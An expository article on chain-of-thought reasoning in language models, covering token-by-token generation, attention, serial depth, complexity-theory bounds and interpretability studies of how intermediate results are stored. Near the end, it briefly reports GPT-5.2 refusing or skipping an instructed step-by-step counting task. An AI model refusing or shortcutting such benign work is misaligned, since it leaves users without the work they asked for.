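# Chain-of-thought reasoning in language models: working memory, self-revision, accuracy and faithfulness

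## What a chain of thought is and how a model produces one

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It may be two short sums for a school problem, or it can run to thousands of words for a competition problem, with abandoned attempts and checks. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined it as "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps" leading to the output. A model that skips this text gives a direct answer. Most current language models write chains of thought because their developers train them to, as Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

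The steps can help only if they come before the answer, because a model writes from left to right and takes its own earlier text as input for everything it writes later. An explanation that follows an answer cannot have contributed to it. When Wei and colleagues prompted models to give the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning.

### How a model writes one token at a time

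A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) includes a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens.

A language model generates text in a loop. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers that the network learned during training. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token position and outputs one vector per position, called a hidden state. In the 2025 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin put the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126, and each of its hidden states holds 16,384 numbers. After the last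 layer, a final component turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

One such run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and its only output is a prediction for the next token. The software picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass. The loop stops when the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response. The text grows with each pass, but the network's learned numbers, called weights, stay fixed.

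Inside a layer, one component (the feedforward network) works on each position separately. Another, attention, carries information from one position to another. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" needs something from the vector for "chicken", and attention supplies it. The computation at position i begins by multiplying the incoming vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares the query with the key of every position j up to and including i:

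score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

Here dₖ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted sum of the values, Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer does this many times in parallel with different matrices, 128 times in Llama 3.1 405B, so that each copy can pick out different information. The weights depend on the content of the text, so at a token near the end of a long calculation, one particular number many lines above can get a large weight and the rest of the text almost none.

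In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values stay the same however much text follows. The software can therefore store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every pass, and this doesn't change the predictions. For each new token, the network computes one new query, key and value in every attention computation and takes all the earlier keys and values from the cache.

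### One school problem, with and without steps

In a widely used test problem, reproduced on Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* page, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest at the farmers' market for $2 each. The task is to work out how many dollars she makes every day.

To answer directly, the model must write 18 as its first number after the question. It has to work out which quantities to subtract, subtract them, and double the result, all in the hidden states of a single forward pass. A large model may well manage this for such a small problem, but if it fails, a reader has no written steps to check for the mistake.

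With a chain of thought, the model writes 16 - 3 - 4 = 9 and then 9 × 2 = 18. The reference solution in the Hugging Face copy of the dataset has the same two lines. The table compares the passes that produce the important numbers.

| Text available as input | Next token | Arithmetic left for this pass |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone (direct answer) | 18 | Two subtractions and a multiplication |
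| The question, then "16 - 3 - 4 =" | 9 | Two subtractions |
| The question, then "16 - 3 - 4 = 9" and "9 × 2 =" | 18 | One multiplication |

If every number and sign is one token, the two calculations take twelve forward passes, where the direct answer took one. Most of the twelve involve no arithmetic. When the model writes "3" after "16 -", it only has to work out which quantity in the story to subtract next, so the chain spreads both the reading of the problem and the calculation over several passes. Once the model has written "9", that token enters the network at the first layer, like any token in the question, and later passes can retrieve it through attention. Working memory here means a store of partial results that later steps can read, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to the written trace itself.

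Real chains are less tidy than the reference solution. One of the responses to the egg problem in *Quiet-STaR* (2024), a paper on training models to generate reasoning, contains the pointless line 3 + 4 + 16 = 23. The next lines ignore it, subtract correctly and arrive at 18. In an example from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the reasoning adds 3 and 4 to get 6, leaves Janet with 10 eggs and concludes that she earns 20 dollars. The answer that follows redoes the calculation with 7 eggs used and 9 sold, and gives 18. Later tokens can draw on earlier ones, but they don't have to be consistent with them. Faithfulness is the question of whether the written steps match the process that produced the answer.

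### The usual test sets

The egg problem comes from GSM8K, one of five benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) that recur in research on chains of thought.

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take 2 to 8 steps of basic arithmetic; Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MATH consists of 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, and Cobbe and colleagues describe it as significantly more complex than GSM8K.
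- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number.
- GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, contains original mathematics problems that range up to research level.

One AIME problem illustrates how much harder AIME is than GSM8K. The numbers of apples on six trees form an arithmetic sequence. The largest number is double the smallest, the total is 990, and the solver has to find the largest. If the smallest is a, the six numbers add up to 9a, so a is 110 and the answer is 220. The arithmetic is as easy as in Janet's problem, but the solver must first find the equation.

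### History: from scratchpads to reasoning models

The idea of letting a model write out its working predates the term "chain of thought." In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that language models of the time could write simple programs but could not predict their output, and had trouble adding long numbers. They attributed these failures partly to the single forward pass, which allows the same amount of computation for a hard problem as for an easy one. Without changing the architecture, they trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the answer.

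For 29 + 57, the training text went column by column: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0; then the answer, 86. Large enough models trained this way on numbers of up to eight digits could also add many nine- and ten-digit numbers, while models trained without the scratchpad failed completely at those lengths. For computer programs, the scratchpad listed each line as it ran, with the current values of the variables. But somebody had to design the format of the steps for each kind of task and produce training examples in it.

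Wei and colleagues got models to produce chains of thought without further training. They used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the real question, and added written reasoning to each example. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the new one first shows that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model must then answer a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. After the standard example, it answered 27. After the example with reasoning, it wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The researchers used the same eight hand-written examples for nearly all of the arithmetic benchmarks. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more; smaller ones wrote fluent chains that made no sense.

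A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples weren't necessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% with one of OpenAI's models. Their procedure prompts the model twice. The first prompt ends with that sentence, and the model continues with some reasoning. The second prompt consists of the first prompt, that reasoning, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. Hand-written examples suited to the task still worked better, but examples did worse when they were of a different type from the question.

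In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how to train one. Such models are called reasoning models. Raschka cautions against taking the name literally, because in technical use it means a model that outputs an intermediate trace and doesn't imply that the model reasons as people do.

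### Prompted and trained chains

A model produces prompted and trained chains through the same loop of forward passes, but the tendency to write steps has a different source in each. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and the model writes steps because it continues the text in the manner that the examples or the added sentence in its input suggest. Without them, it may go back to answering directly. Training changes the weights so that a chain becomes likely after any hard question, without examples or instructions.

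Earlier models had already been trained to write scratchpads, but they learned to copy steps that people had laid out. *DeepSeek-R1* first describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained without prescribed steps. DeepSeek instructed it only to write its reasoning and then an answer, with markers around each. The company trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and the format correct, not on the content of the reasoning.

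Unlike the short, orderly chains of 2022, the resulting chains run to hundreds or thousands of tokens and include places where the model reconsiders its earlier steps. In one example, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait", goes back to the original equation and starts again. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues had written, fairly for the models they had, that models generating text token by token "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" and that a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable.

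Markers around the reasoning let an interface separate it from the answer, and interfaces often hide it from the user. Raschka considers the markers cosmetic, since a model trained without them would probably reason about as well. They also make it easy to switch the reasoning off. With Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, the software can begin the response with an empty reasoning section. The model treats that section as text it has already written and continues with the answer.

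Many newer models also offer several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model reasons before it answers. The software may pass the chosen level to the model as a line in the prompt. Although this resembles the prompting of 2022, it works because developers have trained the model on such lines, for instance by penalising long chains more heavily at the low setting. The same line would not have the same effect on a model without that training.

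## How written steps extend a fixed number of layers

Each layer of a language model uses the output of the layer below it, so the number of layers limits how many computing steps a forward pass can carry out in sequence, however hard the question is. The number of these sequential steps is the pass's serial depth. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but this doesn't help when each step of a calculation depends on the result of the previous one. When the model writes a token, the next pass starts again at the first layer with that token as input, so the calculation can continue.

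### The way back to the first layer

The key-value cache holds results from all earlier passes, but it does not remove the limit, because each layer has its own part of the cache. When layer 41 works on the current position, it reads keys and values computed from the outputs of layer 40, at this position and at earlier ones. A result that left layer 40 ten tokens ago can therefore enter layer 41 now and go on to layer 42, but it cannot return to layer 40 or below. In Llama 3.1 405B, every route through the network passes through at most 126 layers, even if it starts in the cache.

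*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in a standard transformer (a network built from attention and feedforward layers), information can get from later layers to earlier ones only through a newly written token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries less than 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it in Llama 3.1 405B consists of 16,384 numbers, so the model has to break a long calculation into pieces whose results fit into tokens.

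The number of layers is only a rough measure of depth, because each layer contains several operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count finer steps, each of which combines at most two numbers. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten such steps, since the network can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. By this count, a forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 4,490 in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

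depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the number of entries in a hidden state and S the length of the text in tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 126 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 11,340. Doubling the length of the text adds only one step per layer, so a longer prompt adds little depth to the computation.

Among models with published weights, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. No model in this group that writes a chain of thought had a depth above 17,000. Kimi-K3, which replaces some of its attention with a different mechanism, has noticeably more depth per layer. Companies with closed models publish less, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that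 loop through their layers or feed hidden states back to the first layer can be far deeper, and a later section covers them.

### What a written token costs

A model performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters (the weights used for that token), because each of these weights is used in one multiplication and one addition. In many models N is much smaller than the total number of weights, since each token goes through only some of the feedforward blocks. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion weights for every token, so each token takes about 810 billion operations. Attention to the earlier text adds roughly 4 × L × d × S operations, where L is the number of layers, d is the model's width, and S is the number of tokens in that text. For Llama 3.1 405B, this adds about 1% at 1,000 tokens and doubles the total at 100,000.

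A model with L layers that writes T tokens can perform at most L × T layer steps one after another. The table applies both rules to Llama 3.1 405B and a question of 200 tokens, leaving out the extra computation for attention. The pass that reads the question also produces the first written token, so T tokens need only T - 1 further passes.

| Tokens written, including the answer | Operations, including reading the question | Layer steps in sequence, at most |
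|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct answer) | 162 trillion | 126 |
| 12 (as in the egg problem) | 171 trillion | 1,512 |
| 1,000 | 971 trillion | 126,000 |

Reading the question accounts for most of the operations in the first two rows. But the model processes the 200 positions in parallel, so these operations form a sequence only 126 layers long. The twelve-token chain adds less than 6% to the operations and allows a sequence twelve times as long.

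L × T is an upper limit on the number of sequential layer steps. Real chains stay below it because many tokens only complete a phrase, and the model could have written them without the token just before. The same number of operations can also involve far fewer sequential steps. Ten separate chains of 100 tokens use about as much computation as one chain of 1,000, but each has at most 12,600 layer steps in sequence. Filler tokens such as dots also add operations, but they don't carry any result back to the first layer.

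### Following five objects through a list of swaps

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and the question lists swaps between pairs of places. The task is to say which object ends up in place 3. A model with a chain of thought can write out the whole row after each swap.

| Swap | Row after the swap |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
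| places 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| places 4 and 5 | C E B A D |
| places 2 and 3 | C B E A D |

The answer is E. To write the first letter after the third swap, the model finds that swap in the question, sees that place 1 changes with place 3, and copies the letter from place 3 of the previous row, which is C. It would do the same for the thousandth swap. Each letter needs only a few lookups, and the chain grows by five letters per swap.

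To answer directly, a model has to process the whole list of swaps in one pass. It could do this in parallel, merging the first two swaps into one rearrangement while it merges the next two, and then merging the results in pairs. Five swaps take three rounds of merging, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. A model with 126 layers may well have enough layers for any list that a person would type. But the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays the same, so for any given network, some lists are too long for this method.

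Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this task in which each item is an arbitrary rearrangement of five objects. Models that learned to write the intermediate rows solved the task, while those that had to answer directly mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing among five objects.

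To test whether those rows helped only by giving the training more to learn from, the researchers trained a third group of networks to predict the intermediate rows without getting them back as input. These networks had the same information in training but no extra serial steps, and they did not master the task. Even with few layers, they did well at moderate lengths on adding up numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, which a network can do in parallel. Together, the results are good evidence that the steps help on serial tasks because they are fed back, at least in small networks that learn a single task.

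### What a fixed depth rules out

There might be a shallower method than merging in pairs. To rule that out, theorists compare transformers with classes of problems that complexity theory has studied for decades. Some of these classes are defined using circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. For inputs of length n, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

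- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve if each gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can count, sort and multiply.
- NC¹ allows gates with only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of n, as in the method of merging swaps.
- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with a working memory proportional to log n, enough to remember a few positions in the input.
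- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, but they have not proved that any later class is larger than the one before it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) lists even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. Most statements below that a transformer "cannot" solve a problem therefore depend on the widely held belief that these classes differ.

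Without a chain, standard models of the transformer lie within TC⁰. The proofs replace each layer with a circuit of constant depth, and because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has constant depth. They assume that numerical precision grows as log n bits, just enough to represent a position in a text of length n. The attention may be the usual softmax or an idealised form that averages over the highest-scoring positions. Li and colleagues proved that the class shrinks to AC⁰ if precision stays constant, as it does with the 16- or 32-bit numbers of real hardware, and arithmetic rounds after every addition. Such a network can't tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an even or an odd number of 1s.

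Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a problem about rearranging five objects. So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe, no transformer that satisfies the assumptions above can track five objects through lists of swaps of every length in one pass. Parity, the question of whether the number of 1s is even or odd, is easier because the order of the bits, unlike the order of swaps, doesn't matter, and a circuit can just count the 1s. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, obtained similar results for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, which are closer to school mathematics. A transformer of fixed depth can solve these problems with a chain of thought but, if a similar conjecture holds, cannot solve them without one.

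### How much a longer chain adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes.

| Steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can decide in one reading, including the five objects |
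| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little or no computational power. Under slightly different assumptions about the arithmetic, Li and colleagues showed that a model with that many steps still can't solve any problem outside TC⁰. If every written token were a 0 or a 1, a chain of log₂ n tokens could take only n different forms. A circuit can check all n at the same time and keep the one consistent with the model's own choices, so extra width can replace the chain. A chain of n tokens could take 2ⁿ forms, far too many to check this way.

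In the proof for P, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Because the network can't store the tape, each token it writes records one machine step, giving the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To take the next step, a forward pass adds up all the moves to find the head's current position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol it left. About n² steps, and therefore about n² tokens, are enough to determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way connections, a problem that a transformer without a chain probably can't solve in general.

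Li and colleagues reached a similar result by having each token record the output of one gate in a circuit. A chain of T tokens can then imitate any circuit with T gates, however deep, because later steps can read a gate's recorded value instead of recomputing it. This works even with constant numerical precision, but it allows a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit's layout encoded in the position embeddings.

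Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions are also idealised. They assume precision that grows with the logarithm of the total text length, and attention that weights all the top-scoring positions equally and gives the rest no weight. They also modify the network so that a position cannot attend to itself and each part of a layer can rescale chosen components of the hidden state. The upper limits in the table hold without these changes. The idealised attention may not matter much, since Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention, with logarithmic precision and no limit on the chain, can simulate any Turing machine.

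### How long a chain has to be

These results show that a long enough chain suffices, but not how short it could be. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain lengths for a simplified transformer in which each attention computation reads only the highest-scoring position. These bounds don't depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes.

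For parity, the proof fixes some of the input bits so that they draw all of the attention. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing some more bits determines every token in the chain and the answer, while many bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so the answer can't be determined yet. This contradiction means the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input. Similar arguments apply to computing the middle digits of a product, finding the median of a list, and deciding reachability (whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another).

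*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a different simplification, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which limits the flow of information between positions. Wherever the text is cut, the part before the cut can pass on only a summary of a fixed number of bits, made without knowledge of what follows, and a fixed number of individual tokens, selected using the later part. Under this limit, three problems need chains that grow at least in proportion to the input: majority (whether there are more 1s than 0s), reachability, and triplet matching (whether two numbers in a list and the last one add up to a multiple of a given number).

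| Problem | Simplified model | Chain grows at least with | Known method needs about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | One position per attention computation | n | n |
| Product of two n-digit binary numbers | One position per attention computation | n | n log n |
| Median of n numbers | One position per attention computation | n | n |
| Reachability | One position per attention computation | edges × log(nodes) | edges × log(nodes) |
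| Majority of n bits | BAPO | n | n log n |
| Triplet matching in n numbers | BAPO | n | n |
| Reachability | BAPO | edges | nodes² |

The two models differ on how hard parity and majority are. Parity is easy for a BAPO because the summary passed to the later part of the text needs only one bit, recording whether the count so far is even or odd. For majority, the summary must contain the count itself, which needs more bits as the text grows. Yet majority takes only one gate in TC⁰. How hard a problem looks depends on which bottleneck a theory assumes, and nobody has shown that either theory captures the one that limits real language models.

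Some problems that need a chain of thought can be solved with one shorter than the input. For example, if each entry in a list names another entry, a model can follow k of these pointers by writing k tokens, even if the list is very long.

Tomlinson and colleagues compared their bounds with the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 500 instances of each problem at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning on, it was almost perfect at every effort level, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. On easy tasks such as finding the largest number, GPT-5.2 didn't use more tokens for longer lists. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size 101, but got only about three quarters of the majority problems right.

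Proportional growth fits the theory, but it reflects the tokens the models used, which may be more than they needed. A second experiment came closer to measuring the minimum. The researchers switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and had it write visible steps within a word limit. On reachability and triplet matching at size 101, limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words gave nearly perfect results. Short budgets do fail, but the theorem can't predict at which size, because it applies to inputs that grow without limit. At size 101 there may be little to keep track of, since the count of 1s among 101 bits fits into seven bits.

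### From what is possible to what a model learns

These proofs all concern what a network could compute with suitable weights. Boman (2026) warns in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that they don't establish what a trained model has learned, and that a model's failure doesn't prove its architecture incapable. Parity, for example, lies in TC⁰, and researchers have constructed transformers that solve it without a chain, but ordinary training doesn't find those solutions for long inputs. Because every bit can change the answer, even a tiny deviation in the weights makes the result wrong. With a chain that records the parity after each bit, each step depends on only a few tokens, and training succeeds.

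Amiri and colleagues tested how much of that chain a small transformer needs on strings of up to 500 bits by keeping only every second step, every third step and so on. Training still worked with about a third of the steps, but not with far fewer. So chains can be necessary in practice for problems that complexity theory counts as solvable without them. The theorems also don't explain why a chain helps with Janet's eggs, because a problem that small poses no difficulty for a network with dozens of layers.

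Training can also teach a model to write the chains that the theory requires, at least in a simple setting. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent, the standard training method, teaches a one-layer transformer to follow a state through a list of changes. One version of the task corresponds to following a single object through rearrangements of the row and writing its place after each one. For object A in the table of swaps, that chain would be 2, 5, 5, 4, 4. The proof covers a problem outside TC⁰, if the usual conjecture is true. But the training examples contained the correct intermediate states, so the proof doesn't show that a model would discover such a chain by itself.

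The task affects how far the learned procedure extends to longer lists. A model trained on short lists can handle far longer ones if exactly one change leads from any state to any other, as when a dial turns by some number of positions. With rearrangements of five objects, it can handle only lists that are longer by a constant factor. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move an object from place 1 to place 3, for example, so the changes are harder to tell apart by their effect. Attention then spreads over other lines of the problem instead of focusing on the relevant one. In the experiments, accuracy also fell soon after the training length on the five-object task, but stayed nearly perfect at much greater lengths on the dial-like task.

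Huang and colleagues also proved that repeated training on the model's own output can extend this range. In each round, the model writes chains for lists twice as long as before, trains on them, and can then handle lists of double that length. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the target length. In their experiments, several rounds raised performance on the five-object task to the level of the other task.

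Large models don't always use a procedure available to them. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to count the 1s in a string step by step, with its internal reasoning switched off, it often refused or gave a wrong total without working through the steps. With internal reasoning switched on, it was almost always right.

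## How models store and retrieve intermediate results

A long chain helps only if later forward passes can find what earlier ones produced. Each written token leaves two records, the token itself in the visible text and the keys and values that the software caches for that position.

### What the text and the cache can carry

A single token carries very little information, but the whole text is enough to restart the process. Suppose the software deletes the cache after the model has written "16 - 3 - 4 = 9" in the egg problem. The software can run the network over the question and this line again and recover the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences. This takes only one pass, however many passes the writing took, because all the tokens are now known. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, therefore describe the tokens as the only thing that persists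 from one pass to the next, since the cache only saves recomputing the keys and values.

The cache has far more room, because it holds keys and values from every layer. At the "9" in the egg problem, these could represent what the 9 counts, which operation comes next, or a result that the model never writes. The cache is computed entirely from the tokens and the weights, so it adds no information to the text. It does store results that later positions can use without recomputing them, but only in layers above the one that produced them.

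Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. This person would write down results, perhaps without the sums behind them or in private abbreviations. They also describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones, and writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. A second program might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads, so it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52. Both records work equally well as memory, but a reader would misunderstand the second. To find out how a model uses a stored value, researchers have to change the value and see what happens.

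### Written numbers as program variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. Dynamic programming solves the grid task by adding each cell's number to the larger of the best totals above it and to its left, which gives the best total for that cell. If the rows are (1, 3) and (2, 5), the best totals are (1, 4) and (3, 9), so the answer is 9.

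When the researchers trained the model to answer directly, it had trouble multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With a chain of thought, it was almost always right. The researchers then removed words such as "carry" from the training chains, leaving only numbers and symbols. The chains became unreadable, but accuracy hardly changed and was sometimes higher.

In another version, a single vector replaced the tokens for each intermediate number. The vector had ten entries per digit, with a 1 marking the digit's value. Accuracy stayed about the same on multiplication but fell by 9% on 4 × 5 grids, where the numbers are larger. For these tasks, the chain evidently has to contain the intermediate numbers, but not necessarily as words or even ordinary tokens. When one vector had to cover two neighbouring cells, however, each step required up to three times as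 much computation, and the model could no longer work out values of more than two digits.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model used the stored numbers by replacing one with a random number and letting the model continue. The table shows what happened when they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7.

| Step | Original chain | Chain with the altered carry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 21, so write 1 and carry 2 | 21, so write 1, but carry 4 |
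| 9 × 7 plus the carry | 65, so write 5 and carry 6 | 67, so write 7 and carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 plus the carry | 34, so write 4 and carry 3 | 34, so write 4 and carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 plus the carry | 59 | 59 |
| Result | 59,451 | 59,471 |

The model used the altered carry even though it contradicted the 21 beside it, just as a program uses whatever value a variable currently has. Such changes took effect more often on the grid task than in multiplication, where shortcuts were the most common reason for failure. While the model was multiplying 7967 by 1, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but when the model put the digits together, it still wrote 7967, apparently copying the number from the question. Unlike a program, which always gets the stored value when it reads a variable, a trained network may have learned an easier route that bypasses it.

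The model in this study was trained on one fixed layout for each task, which encouraged it to rely on the written numbers. A later section covers experiments that truncate or corrupt whole chains from models without such training.

### Iteration heads

To use a stored value, the network must first find it. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) explains how very small transformers do this. The networks had two layers with one attention head each (one of the attention computations that large models run in parallel), and they learned tasks that update a state item by item. For the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, the text consists of these four inputs, an end marker and the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose the network has written the first two parities and must now write the third.

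1. The head in the first layer attends to the end marker and retrieves its position, 5.
2. The newest token is at position 7. The first feedforward network combines the two positions, 7 - 5 + 1 = 3, which gives the number of the next input.
3. The head in the second layer attends to position 3 and fetches the 1 there.
4. The second feedforward network combines this 1 with the previous parity, also 1, and the output is 0.

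The network doesn't have to fetch the previous parity because it has just written that token, which is now at the current position. Cabannes and colleagues call the whole pattern an iteration head. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes these heads as attending to the model's own earlier tokens to carry results forward, but in the original circuit, attention fetches the next input. In ordinary chains, the last result is often several tokens or lines back, so attention has to fetch that too.

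The trained networks followed this pattern. They still made no errors when the researchers removed all other attention, but disrupting the focus of either head reduced accuracy almost to chance. Finding the inputs was also separate from calculating with them. A network that had learned to copy its input could learn parity perfectly when the researchers retrained only its second feedforward network.

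Not every network used this circuit. Networks with small hidden states sometimes learned to attend to every second input. One-layer networks have no second head but could still write correct chains for parity. Cabannes and colleagues expect large models to contain similar circuits but point out that attention in these models is much harder to interpret.

### When sub-answers appear inside the model

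An iteration head computes each state just before writing it. A large model might instead solve the problem while reading the question and then copy the results into its chain. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this with problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Given three solved examples in the prompt, the models wrote chains in a fixed form, repeating both equations, calculating B = 5, substituting that value into the equation for A and getting 6.

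The researchers looked for the values of A and B using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict one quantity from a hidden state. They trained a separate probe for every position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, and tested each on 2,000 problems with different sums. Before the chain began, the best probes for Qwen2.5-7B predicted B correctly in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. During the chain, both figures were above 97%, and the probes became accurate a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. All nine models showed the same pattern. When the question also contained an equation that the answer didn't need, such as C = 4 + 5, no probe predicted C correctly more than 44% of the time.

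Kudo and colleagues next used activation patching. They copied hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on a second problem, one equation and four layers at a time, to test their effect on the answer. The visible text stayed the same. States from the chain could change the final answer to that of the first problem, while states from the question had little effect. So the answer can follow the cached states even when they conflict with the visible text. The model also relied on the most recent statement of each fact. When it wrote B = 5, it depended on the equation B = 2 + 3 as repeated in the chain, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question.

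The patching results are stronger evidence than the probes. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed that a hidden state can contain a value that an ordinary probe fails to read. Merin compared hidden states at the last token of prompts that differed only in one digit of the question, and could identify the digit in at least 79% of cases on average in each of four models. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, never got above 52%, even after training on 45,000 questions. A probe can also read a value at a position where the model does not use it. When Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country in which a given city lies, a probe could read the country at the last token in 92 to 100% of cases, but replacing the whole hidden state there, in any layer up to the 20th, had no effect. The model used the country earlier, at the position of the city's name.

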